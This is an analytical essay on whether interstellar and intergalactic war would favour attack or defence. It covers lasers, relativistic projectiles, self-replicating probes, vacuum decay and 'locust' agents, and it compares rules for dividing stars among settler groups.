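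An attacker could try to clear a path for its projectiles. Centauri Dreams' *Lasers* (2012) describes two methods that engineers have suggested for peaceful starships. Alan Bond, a designer of the 1970s Daedalus probe, proposed sending a cloud of dust ahead of the craft to vaporise larger particles, and Gregory Matloff and Eugene Mallove proposed using a laser or particle beam to push obstacles aside. A weapon that used the second method would point its beam towards the target, which could reveal the attack.

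Once the defenders have found a projectile, they need to push it only slightly off course and then blind it or make it use up its steering fuel, so that it can't correct its path. It will then almost certainly fly on through empty space. According to the critique, pushing a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules, which looks far too high. Boiling material off one side with a laser would take roughly 10¹⁵ joules at the efficiency achieved in laboratory tests, and even the pressure of light alone would do it for less than a fifth of the critique's figure. Launching the projectile takes about 10²⁶ joules, so even if the critique were right, deflecting it would take about a millionth of that energy.

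Wiblin calls this difference in energy "the heart of the defensive advantage" against such weapons, but neither side would run short of energy. A quintillion (10¹⁸) projectiles of one kilogram each would use up an asteroid about 100 kilometres wide and little more than one second of the attacker's 10³⁵ watts. If they all arrived within an hour and each laser station could deal with a thousand a second (Millidge speaks of hundreds or thousands), the defenders would need 280 billion stations, nearly three for every star in the galaxy.

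The contest therefore depends on tracking, and it resembles the earlier example of a ship under missile attack, in which growth on both sides helped the attacker. The defenders are better off than the ship was, because a one-kilogram projectile has little room for sensors and fuel, and the attacker has to find billions of scattered habitats instead of a single ship. Millidge judges that the defence "seems favoured" here, which is fair but much less secure than his argument about lasers.

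### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a civilisation, but to take its galaxy the attackers have to arrive and stop. Stopping is the hard part, because lasers at home can help them speed up but nobody will slow them down at the other end. They have to bring fuel for braking.

A ship whose engines expel exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light must carry about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives if it brakes from 0.9c. If it brakes from 0.1c, it needs only 1.7 tonnes, but the journey from Andromeda takes 25 million years instead of 2.8 million. Wiblin estimates that the means of slowing down weigh about as much as the fleet itself, which would be right for these engines only at about 7 per cent of the speed of light.

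The critique points out that a ship could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail to drag against the thin gas between the galaxies. This saves much of the fuel an attack would need, but the drag would still reveal the fleet by making the gas glow, as Millidge had already noted. He expects a large fleet to be visible for thousands of years while the defenders prepare, however it brakes.

The invaders would then face a civilisation with all its industry close by, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge would therefore save invasion for late in the war, and use small probes that build copies of themselves and then industry from local material. These could grow in the wreckage and fight from inside the galaxy, where the targeting lag is only hundreds or thousands of years. Until then, the attackers would have to fight almost blind, because light from the damage done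 by their first laser strike would not reach Andromeda until five million years after they fired.

### What the defenders give up

In Millidge's essay, a safe civilisation is very different from a rich one. The safe civilisation cannot gather its people and industry around stars, or keep anything important near the black hole at the galaxy's centre. He wants it to take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions upon billions of moving habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors. It would also think more slowly, since the fastest and most powerful minds need their parts close together. It could not live in dense cities and scatter only when warned of an attack, because lasers would arrive without warning.

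Emptying a star takes a long time, because lifting all the gas out of the Sun against its gravity would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 million years. Settlers who started as soon as they arrived would still have a fixed and predictable star for much of that period.

Fuel may also be a problem. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, observed in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, that hydrogen is extremely hard to fuse outside a star. Deuterium, its heavier form, is much easier to fuse, but only two or three hydrogen atoms in every hundred thousand are deuterium. If mature technology cannot fuse ordinary hydrogen in a habitat, the defenders cannot use most of the fuel that Millidge assumes they have, and they still have to stay near the stars.

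The defence ratio should count these losses in D, the defender's spending. Millidge compares the energy each side uses in the war itself, and by that measure defence takes little energy. But if living in scattered habitats reduces a galaxy's output by a tenth, the defenders lose that tenth every year, even if Andromeda never attacks.

### Does his conclusion survive?

The conclusion that defence has the advantage mostly holds for two equal and prepared galaxies. Correcting the aperture makes the narrow beams much harder to produce, and correcting the other mistakes changes little. The critique also concludes that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies, but for different reasons.

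Some of its remaining objections fail. It argues that lasers across a galaxy could not act together because no signal could cross the galaxy during an attack, but the attackers could agree on a timetable a hundred thousand years beforehand. It also argues, correctly, that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, but Millidge never relies on hiding the civilisation. An observer in Andromeda could see every habitat and still not know where each would be five million years later.

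Millidge's claim that such a war would use more resources than it gained is weaker, because he gives no figures for either amount. Suppose Andromeda spends 1 per cent of its output on the war for ten million years, which equals 100,000 years of its full output. If it won and then held the Milky Way for a billion years, it would gain about 10,000 times what it had spent. Leaving aside damage from retaliation, the war would lose resources on average only if its chance of success were below one in 10,000.

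The same doubt applies to an example that both Millidge and Wiblin use, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. They think it would leave its neighbours alone because invading them would use more material than it captured. But a patient paperclip maker that expected to win would have strong reason to invade. Peace between galaxies depends much more on how hard they are to conquer than on how many resources an attempt would use.

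### Closer together

Millidge acknowledges that defence has less of an advantage over shorter distances. Between neighbouring stars, or in a galaxy that rival groups share, he thinks attack and defence are "much more finely balanced", with defence only slightly ahead. Lasers are more dangerous at these distances because the attacker's targeting information is years or centuries old instead of millions of years old. Projectiles give less warning and are harder to pick out against the background.

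Millidge expects each galaxy to end up with one owner. If two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time, he expects a short war early on to decide which group gets it. MacAskill's claim is about star systems, and the three groups in the opening example live side by side in one galaxy. Their 10,000 systems would fit into a sphere with a radius of about 84 light-years at the density of stars near the Sun. Millidge's analysis implies that these groups would have only a little of the protection that galaxies have, and he expects settlers in their position to go to war.

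Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technology, similarly said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that war looks unlikely at some scales and not at others. Earth orbit is dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast. Somebody on Mars is safer because they would have months to get out of a missile's way. As people learn to travel between the stars, however, each solar system may become easy to reach again, and Sandberg doubts that several hostile parties could share one. At the scale of a galaxy, distance might again make conflict too slow. Beyond that, the expansion of the universe carries groups of galaxies apart until not even a signal can cross between them.

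Nautilus, a science magazine, offers a more hopeful view of distance within a single solar system. It predicts that a war between settled worlds such as Mars and Ceres would be one of attrition or exhaustion, because a full assault over such distances might be hard to carry out. That may hold for the next few centuries, but with mature weapons, a distance of one light-hour gives only seven minutes' warning, and a laser with an aperture of 4.4 metres could keep its beam within 300 kilometres of the target.

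The interviewer, crediting the writer Gwern, suggested to Sandberg that attack might have the advantage in space because someone could plan a war in secret and throw an object too fast for its victims to respond. Sandberg answered that this works against planets, but that a space habitat might escape by being 100 metres from where the attacker expected it, and that a free-moving spacecraft is even harder to hit. In his view, attackers can use energy to make up for missing information, but the less they know about a target's position, the more they have to blow up. He conceded that a missile with good information might still find its target, and said that he had not yet worked out what the ultimate missile would be. His answer therefore covers lasers and unguided rocks better than relativistic kill vehicles.

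### Stars as neighbours

The formula for a target's movement implies that the area an attacker has to search grows with the square of the distance. Andromeda is about 600,000 times as far away as the nearest star, so a laser sweep of every place one habitat might be takes about 350 billion times as much energy at Andromeda's distance. From the nearest star, a sweep against a habitat that is under a metre of ice and has changed its velocity by one kilometre per second would need the full output of one Sun for about three weeks. Moving at random works very well as a defence between galaxies, but it is nearly useless between stars unless the habitat moves much faster or has much thicker armour.

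Dyson swarms are in even more danger, because they can't hide. A swarm that catches most of a star's light has to surround most of the star, and the star's path is predictable. An attacker doesn't need enormous lasers either. Over 100 light-years, an emitter eight metres wide can keep its beam within one AU, so a swarm could attack with a vast number of small lasers that didn't have to be in phase. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) mentions a proposal for a much larger laser array, 1,000 kilometres across, to drive a ten-ton craft to another star. By the formula above, it could focus its light to within 50 kilometres at a distance of 4.2 light-years.

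Suppose that every star in the opening example is like the Sun and has a swarm the size of the Earth's orbit. One star's output, aimed at a neighbouring swarm, would light it four times as strongly as its own star does. If the largest group aimed all 6,000 of its stars at one system, the light on the swarm there would be 24,000 times as strong as usual, and anything made of steel would melt. If it attacked all 1,000 of the late group's systems at once, it would have six stars for each. With perfect lasers, it could vaporise all the late group's swarms in under three hours if their collectors weighed ten kilograms per square metre. Mirrored surfaces would slow this down, but a collector has to absorb light to work.

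The star, which is most of what the attacker wanted, would survive undamaged. So δ, the share that the war destroys, would be small in the earlier formula for when attack stops being worthwhile, (1 − δ)v/k. The attacker would still have to send ships to take possession, and these could meet hidden survivors, but most of the system's industry would already be gone.

All four conditions that made a surprise attack tempting in the early Cold War are present: the lasers can hit every target at once, each hit is devastating, nothing stops the beams, and nobody sees them coming. As with missiles, the remedy is the ability to strike back. The late group could keep lasers and stored energy in hidden, moving stations far from its stars, and it would know whom to hit because a beam's direction shows where it came from. The largest group's swarms are just as exposed as its victim's, so a modest hidden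 force might deter an attack.

This would still be defence-dominance in MacAskill's sense, because he counts nuclear deterrence. But it is much less secure than distance, because it can fail in the same ways nuclear deterrence can. The defenders in Millidge's war between galaxies also keep a second strike, though they could probably survive without it. A weak holder facing a neighbouring star might have little other protection.

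### A thousand years' cost for a billion years' gain

Shulman had raised the economic side of the problem in 2023, when Patel asked him whether war in space favours attack or defence. He began with reasons to expect defence to win. Attackers need enormous amounts of energy to get close to the speed of light, a grain of dust can destroy them on the way, and they can send little material compared with what the defenders already have in place.

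He weighed this against how long stars can last. A star gives out its energy over billions of years, and its owner may have no way to use it up faster. Suppose an attack on a star system uses a thousand years of another star's output, and the attacker then holds the system for a billion years. The attacker gets back a million times the energy it used. By the earlier formula, a holder with a defence ratio of 1,000 would have to put a million years' output into its defences before such an attack took as much energy as it gained.

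Shulman's attack is worthwhile only for a very patient attacker. The attacker in the earlier example, who discounts the future at 0.1 per cent a year, would just break even. If all of a holder's neighbours discount the future faster than that, the holder is safe from this attack, provided it takes as many resources as Shulman supposes. But over millions of years one exceptionally patient neighbour would be enough to start a war, and a civilisation that plans to keep its stars for ever is likely to be patient.

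Shulman's own answer to the problem is scorched earth. If defenders could drop their star into a black hole and extract its energy quickly, they could use most of what the attackers came for to fight them. Sandberg's figures in the 80,000 Hours interview suggest this might yield a lot of energy. Matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release almost 40 per cent of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7 per cent for fusing hydrogen into helium.

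Feeding a star to a black hole would probably be too slow to begin after an attack was under way. The outward pressure of light normally limits how fast a black hole can feed, and at that limit a black hole of ten solar masses would need about 18 million years to consume a star like the Sun. A fast projectile launched from the nearest star would give at most a few months' warning. Defenders would therefore have to burn their stars long before anyone threatened them, giving up billions of years of steady energy so that attackers would have less to gain.

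Shulman declined to say whether every star or galaxy would be too hard to be worth attacking, or whether aggressors would win over millions of years. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems strongly favour defence, but Millidge's essay and Sandberg's interview give this view little support at that scale. Between neighbours, Millidge allows only a defence ratio slightly above one, far below the ratio of nine that the late group needs to withstand everyone else.

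Even the distance between galaxies can shrink. Sandberg expects Andromeda to reach the Milky Way in about 5 billion years. If the two galaxies merge, civilisations once protected from each other by 2.5 million light-years would share a single galaxy.

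## What could overcome defence in space

Millidge's case for defence assumes that two galaxies are about equally strong and that the defenders live in small, moving habitats. It also assumes that weapons have to travel between the galaxies, that they destroy only what they hit, and that both sides care what they would lose in a war. Space settlers may not meet these conditions, and they could lose their holdings if even one is missing.

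### The best structures are easy to hit

Dyson swarms are probably the most productive structures anyone could build around a star, but they can't dodge attacks. A holder that scatters into moving habitats instead gives up some of a swarm's output.

The holder can compare that loss with the danger it avoids. Let f be the share of output it loses by scattering, p the chance of an attack in any year, and N the number of years' output it would lose if someone attacked an exposed swarm. Scattering is worthwhile only if

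pN > f

If f is 30 per cent and N is 50 years, the holder should scatter only if it estimates the chance of an attack at more than 0.6 per cent a year.

N could be fairly small, because a swarm can regrow. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes very roughly 100 million joules. An aluminium collector weighing ten kilograms per square metre would collect as much energy as it took to make in about nine days of sunlight at the Earth's distance, if it wasted none. If one millionth of a swarm survived an attack and then doubled every year, the swarm would be back to full size in 20 years. A holder might therefore use its swarm in peacetime and hide a few factories far from the star. Losing the swarm would be a disaster, but the holder would still own the system.

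However, the enemy could keep firing. From the nearest star, the targeting lag is 8.4 years, so by the time the beam arrived, the swarm would be about 340 times larger than it looked when the enemy aimed. A wide enough beam would still burn it, so the enemy could keep its victim poor indefinitely.

Scattering also weakens a holder compared with neighbours that don't scatter. If it halves the late group's output while the other two groups keep their swarms, the late group needs a defence ratio of 18 instead of 9 to withstand them both.

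### Young settlements and old neighbours

A new settlement is far weaker than an old one next to it, whereas Millidge assumes rough equality. Suppose settlers arrive with 1,000 tonnes of machinery and double it every year until they have a full swarm, which at ten kilograms per square metre weighs about half as much as the Earth. This takes 61 years. If k is 1,000 and military strength is proportional to machinery, they need 51 years to reach a thousandth of their final size, when they can first withstand everything a mature neighbouring system could send. Until then, they survive only if no such neighbour attacks in earnest.

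Distance gives the settlers some protection. A neighbour that waits to see them land and then launches a projectile at 0.9c can hit them during those 51 years only if it lives within about 24 light-years. At the density of stars near the Sun, about 230 stars are that close. A neighbour that noticed the settlers' ship in transit could strike from further away.

Technological maturity wouldn't remove this kind of inequality, because the settlers may know everything their neighbours know and still have too few machines. Their best protection is probably their parent group, if it is strong enough to retaliate on their behalf. A small holder that faces a coalition is worse off, because it can't expect to outgrow its weakness.

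### Probes that grow inside the defences

Self-replicating probes, which Millidge introduces late in his imagined war, could take away the protection of distance by building lasers on an asteroid a few light-hours from their targets. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, discusses a version of this idea from the novelist Charlie Stross, in which one malicious civilisation sends out a single probe with instructions to multiply and burn any planet that shows signs of technology. Stone, who later co-wrote the study of whether a first mover could close off space, said he could not conceive of a defence against a probe that watched its victims' defences and redesigned itself to beat them.

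Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied in the comments that Stross's probes kill civilisations while they are still primitive. He thought an advanced civilisation could probably watch for weapons the probes were building and destroy them in time.

Whether he is right depends on how often the defenders look. A probe of mass m₀ that doubles every τ has grown after a time T to

m = m₀ × 2^(T/τ)

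If one tonne of probes doubled every month, there would be about 4,100 tonnes after a year, which a settled system could easily destroy. After five years they would outweigh Ceres. Stone quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the hundred billion or so comets around the Sun are few enough for predators to map and track. Defenders could presumably track them too. To inspect each comet yearly, they would have to check about 3,200 a second, which is not many for a civilisation that uses the energy of a whole star. Comets are also poor places for probes to grow, because sunlight is a hundred million times weaker at 10,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the probes would need another source of power.

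By February 2026 Stone had largely dropped his 2025 view that attack would always win once technology and resources reached their limits. He now expects physics to give defence the advantage, though he says its size is hard to determine. In his follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, he says that probes may be easy to defend against unless someone releases them in uninhabited space, where they can build up their strength.

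One of the defences he suggests, a field of debris around each star system, resembles Millidge's dust screens and works only against fast probes. A one-milligram grain hits a probe moving at only 100 kilometres per second with about 5,000 joules, roughly the energy of a heavy rifle bullet, and a modest shield could stop it. A probe that slow would take 12,600 years to arrive from the nearest star, but some attackers can wait that long.

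Empty systems are therefore a weakness for whoever claims them. If the largest group claims 6,000 systems and watches only 100, an enemy could build an army in any of the other 5,900. MacAskill's argument depends on somebody claiming everything worth having, and this problem suggests that those claims would have to be backed by patrols.

### Vacuum decay

Unlike the weapons discussed so far, which all have to reach their target and then overpower it, vacuum decay would spread by itself at almost the speed of light, and nothing could stop it.

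In quantum field theory, the vacuum is the state in which the fields that fill space have the least energy. Our vacuum may only look like the lowest state, as a hollow halfway up a mountain looks like the bottom to a ball resting in it. Physicists call such a state metastable, or a false vacuum. If a patch of space reached the lower state, it would form a bubble. A bubble of radius R has an energy of roughly

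E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy cost of each unit of the bubble's surface and ε is the energy released by each unit of its volume. A bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε shrinks and vanishes. A larger one grows, because its volume releases more energy than its surface costs. Inside it the constants of nature would be different, and atoms as we know them could not exist. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about a survey of physicists, compares the process to a bomb, since a small trigger releases far more energy than it uses.

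Vacuum decay could happen on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that it may come 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, though still extremely far in the future. The important question for the distribution of resources is whether somebody could cause it.

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. Their average answer was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven respondents chose 70 to 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, predicts metastability. Seven chose 10 per cent or less, many because they expect the Standard Model to fail at such high energies. The other six chose 50 per cent, often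 to say that nobody can know.

The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the twenty answered zero, and five answered 90 per cent or more. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, but the individual answers it describes imply at least 25 per cent. Neither average is very informative, because most people chose one extreme or the other. Some people declined to take part because they feared that journalists would use the results to attack current experiments, and the paper suggests that the same worry may have lowered some of the answers.

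Four of those who answered zero argued that the universe would already have decayed if anything could trigger decay. It began extremely hot and has had 13.8 billion years of violent collisions. This is good evidence that present-day particle accelerators are safe, but Strumia's *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) shows why it is weaker evidence about future technology. Cosmic rays may have collided at extremely high energies, but only a few particles at a time. Very many such particles have never collided at once, so the universe's survival is no evidence about a machine designed to make them do so.

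Building that machine looks close to impossible. The essay *Destroying the universe* calculates that creating a large enough bubble in the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule, the energy an electric kettle uses in half a second. The difficulty is that a great many Higgs particles would have to converge as a single wave from every direction at once, and ordinary collisions produce mostly debris.

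Tiny black holes might also set off decay, although physicists disagree about whether they could. Making one might take a collision at the Planck energy, where gravity becomes important between individual particles. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* treats such collisions as a possible trigger in themselves. An accelerator built with today's methods would have to be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way to reach the Planck energy.

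The essay puts the overall chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25 per cent. Most of this comes from unknown physics, with 10 per cent from the Higgs field and 16 per cent from whatever theory eventually explains quantum gravity. The 16 per cent figure is close to a guess, as the essay more or less says.

### One holder against all the others

Vacuum decay would destroy stars without capturing them, so it would not change the defence ratio. Even if every star in the opening example were impossible to conquer, any group able to start a bubble of vacuum decay could end the arrangement by destroying all the others, whether it held one star or 6,000. The groups' 10,000 systems fit into a sphere about 168 light-years across, so a bubble that began at one edge would reach the other in about 168 years.

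Stone's argument in 2025 was about numbers. If N independent holders each have a probability p of triggering such a disaster in a century, the chance that nobody has done so after T centuries is

(1 − p)^(NT)

The 10,000 systems have at least an even chance of lasting a billion years only if p is below about one in 144 billion. Stone concludes that over long enough periods a disaster is practically certain. He thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering across the galaxy, and threats of retaliation would not deter someone with that motive.

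Toby Ord commented on Stone's post with a simple model that shows why settlement helps at first. Suppose each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and that survivors can resettle any planet that fails. With one planet, the risk of losing everything is about 10 per cent per century, and with two it is about 1 per cent. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk of losing everything is 63 per cent per century.

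Both calculations treat each settlement as an independent chance of disaster. But if each group in the opening example controls what happens in all its systems, there may be only three independent decision-makers. Ord notes that a well-governed star system need not be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen. Stone's second essay adds that advanced civilisations may come to agree on moral questions, or may all run similar AI systems. Agreement that nobody should destroy the universe would remove most of the risk, but it would have to be almost universal and last as long as the stars.

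Stone had put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 per cent, partly on the ground that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden objected that the laws allow a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. A lower-energy vacuum might likewise exist and be out of reach. Finnveden is right that Stone's inference fails, but that doesn't show that decay can't be triggered. Stone's own confidence that any galaxy-wide risk is real, vacuum decay or otherwise, now varies between 20 and 70 per cent "depending on the day".

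Could some holders outrun the bubble? *Destroying the universe* shows that galaxies at the edge of settlement might, because the expansion of the universe limits how far a bubble can ever travel. If each settled galaxy triggers decay after a delay τ, settlers stay ahead only if their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, exceeds

e^(−τ/T)

where T is about 17 billion years, a measure of how fast the universe will be expanding. With a delay of a million years, they would have to travel within about 0.006 per cent of the speed of light. Slower settlers would lose almost everything if triggers were common.

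Preventing anyone from building the trigger would be safer. Ord would like all settlements to share a constitution that forbids advanced weapons, and another commenter suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers. Stone considers capping each holder's resources below what a trigger would require. Such a cap would work well if a trigger needed a galaxy-sized accelerator, but not if somebody found a way to build one that needed only a kilojoule of precisely aimed energy.

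Defence-dominance makes such rules harder to enforce, because nobody can invade a star system to dismantle a forbidden machine. Settlers would have to accept the rules and the inspectors before they left, while someone could still stop them. If defences were excellent and a working trigger existed, the smallest holder could also blackmail the largest into giving up stars. Such a threat is hard to believe, though less so if the person making it doesn't want to go on living.

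### Holders that ignore the cost

A holder of resources can deter a rational enemy by ensuring that the enemy would lose more than it gained from conquest. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what happens if some competitors don't weigh losses against gains in this way. He was examining the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with good values need not be at a disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would settle the same stars and build the same weapons, and would differ only in what they eventually did with their resources.

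Carlsmith's counterexample is the locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would destroy it by copying this strategy. Even a paperclip maximiser would rather agree with its rivals to slow down, but a locust has no reason to accept such a deal because it wants to burn resources.

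Unless defence has a very large advantage over attack, a group with locusts for neighbours has to put much of its resources into defence even in peacetime. If the largest group in the opening example turns into locusts and puts all 6,000 units of its resources into weapons, and k is 10, the late group has to devote 600 of its 1,000 units to defence for as long as the locusts last. Two ordinary rivals could agree to disarm, but locusts may have less reason to because, as Carlsmith points out, they like building weapons.

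Still, not every locust would attack. One that cares about growth would avoid a war in which it lost five systems for each one it captured, because the war would make it smaller. Only a locust that enjoys consumption for its own sake would fight regardless of losses, and it would soon be weaker than neighbours that had saved their strength. Deterrence should therefore work on locusts that care about growth, which are the kind that competition favours. A holder needs defences strong enough to stop the other kind outright. During the talk, Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" and tried "power maximizer" instead, which fits only the kind that cares about growth.

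He was surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours defence. A commenter on the talk put the probability at perhaps 80 per cent, a personal judgement based on the familiar points about distance and the difficulty of crossing it. The commenter concluded that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but accepted that the most efficient structures might be easy targets. The commenter counted vacuum decay as a separate danger because it wins nobody any resources.

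Even when defence has the advantage, locusts could reach many unclaimed stars before anyone else. The step from 80 to 20 per cent assumes that they would take nothing of value in that case. The commenter similarly suggests that a race to launch probes might favour people who don't stop to reflect.

### The case that settlement leads to war

Two critics of space settlement think that ordinary fear would be enough to cause war, without locusts or exotic physics. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would drift apart in culture, ideology and eventually biology. No common government could keep order among them, because its messages and forces would take years to arrive. Each settlement would have weapons able to destroy others and reason to fear an attack. Torres modelled this on Thomas Hobbes's account of life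 without a ruler, in which people attack one another out of fear as well as greed.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related argument about the solar system in *Dark Skies* (2020). Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can steer one towards it, so settlers who move asteroids for industry also acquire weapons. In the comments on his own post, Stone recalls that Deudney regards a self-sufficient colony on Mars as a point of no return, because the colony would develop its own culture and the Earth could no longer control it.

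*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. It accepts that planners should consider the risk of enormous suffering in space, but argues that taking such arguments too seriously is more dangerous because it could delay or prevent settlement.

Torres and Deudney disagree with Millidge less than it seems, because they are writing about much shorter distances than those between galaxies. The worlds Deudney discusses are light-minutes or light-hours apart. Torres's include neighbouring stars, where even Millidge thinks defence has only a slight advantage.

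The sources differ more over whether a victim would know who attacked it. Millidge considers a war with only two sides, so the victim would know. In a galaxy with thousands of independent settlements, an attacker could hide its identity by using a probe that built its weapons from a local asteroid, or by launching a projectile from an empty system that nobody owned. The threat of a second strike would not deter an attacker that expected to stay anonymous.

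The other difference is fear of a first strike. Millidge's scattered defenders could absorb the first blow, so they gain little by attacking early. People on planets may not get a chance to retaliate. Suppose a settlement that suffers a surprise attack keeps a tenth of what it has, while one that strikes first keeps nine tenths. If q is the chance that its neighbour will attack, waiting leaves it with 1 − 0.9q on average, so striking first is better when q is above 11 per cent. If the neighbour can reliably retaliate, so that whoever attacks first keeps only a fifth, striking first is better only when q is above 89 per cent.

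Distance makes it harder to keep q low. If a worried settlement sends a question to the nearest star, it waits 8.4 years for the answer. At a hundred light-years the wait is two centuries, and the government that sent the answer may have fallen by the time it arrives.

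## How the first allocation would be made and who would gain

If defences between stars hold, and nobody sets off a disaster that ends every claim at once, the first allocation depends on what happens in a very short time. The 10,000 systems in the opening example lie within about 84 light-years of their centre, so ships leaving the centre at half the speed of light could reach all of them in about 170 years. The groups then hold them for a billion years, about six million times as long.

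### The energy needed to reach every galaxy

A civilisation that controlled a star's energy could claim galaxies quickly, because launching probes would take little of that energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within its reach. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. If their plan works, aliens from millions of galaxies have had time to get here, which deepens the puzzle. The same calculations show how little energy it might take to claim a galaxy.

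The plan starts by taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm. Machines on the surface use power from one square kilometre of solar panels to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where it becomes collectors that beam back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, that half the planet is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Each batch powers the mining of a larger one, so Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of it mined in the last four.

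The swarm then launches probes with something like an electromagnetic gun, which wastes half the energy. Each probe delivers a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build industry from an asteroid. For comparison, the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees. The probe needs fuel only for braking, so the type of rocket determines how fast it can travel.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Probes sent | Time the swarm needs to power the launches |
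|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

On arrival, each machine would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to claim almost every star that anyone from the solar system could ever reach.

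Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about dust and rocket efficiency. A speck of dust can destroy a probe at these speeds, and the number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the density of the dust. They estimate that reaching the most distant galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 31 probes, and they allow 40. Ten times as much dangerous dust would raise the estimate to about 740 trillion. If the smallest workable machine weighs 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take the swarm between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is short compared with the life of a star but long enough for politics to change many times.

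In the Forethought essay, MacAskill uses this result to argue that settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. He writes that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small craft to every star in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy. The numbers support his estimate. A fusion probe that brakes from half the speed of light has a mass of about 20 kilograms at launch, and sending one to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would take about 18 minutes of the swarm's output.

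Each 35-tonne fission probe carries as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in about ten months, so nobody is likely to launch millions of them before building at least part of a swarm. The 31 years of construction, and the unknown time before anyone can make a machine that copies itself in space, are therefore a better guide than the hours of sunlight to how long people have to agree on an allocation.

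### What each rule rewards

MacAskill mentions three ways to divide the stars: whoever arrives first keeps them, the highest bidder buys them, or someone applies a principled procedure. Regulators have already used versions of all three, on a smaller scale, for satellites. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, considers countries' applications for most orbital positions in the order they arrive. For some frequency bands, it instead reserves a position for every country, however poor. Governments have also auctioned such rights, and in 1996 the telephone company MCI paid the United States $682.5 million to broadcast from one orbital position.

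The three groups in the opening example show how much the allocation rule matters. They divided the stars by who arrived first, so their shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent reflect their ability to launch. Suppose the fast group, which got 6,000 systems, has 30 per cent of the wealth and 10 per cent of the people, the second group has 50 per cent of the wealth and 20 per cent of the people, and the late group has 20 per cent of the wealth and 70 per cent of the people.

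| Rule | Fast group | Rich group | Late group | What the rule turns into stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Launch capacity |
| Auction | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Wealth |
| Equal share for each person | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | Population |
| A rule that all three must accept | 5,467 | 3,067 | 1,467 | What each could get without a deal |

The auction row assumes that the systems are alike and that each group bids the same fraction of its wealth. Bidders could pay only with what they had or could borrow at the time, so the stars would be very cheap for the power they supply. If the whole world bid an entire year's output, roughly $115 trillion, the average system would sell for $11.5 billion, about the price of an aircraft carrier. A star like the Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. An auction would therefore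 give a permanent lead in resources to groups that might have only a temporary lead in available money.

An auction also needs someone to collect the money, because nobody owns the stars beforehand. Suppose the groups have 100 units of money in total and each bids half of what it has. The late group pays 10 of its 20 units for its 2,000 systems. If the organisers share the proceeds equally among everyone alive, the late group gets back 35 units and ends up with 45, more than either of the others. This compensates the group if money can still buy stars afterwards. If the other groups refuse to sell, the late group has exchanged a lasting asset for money that may soon be worth very little.

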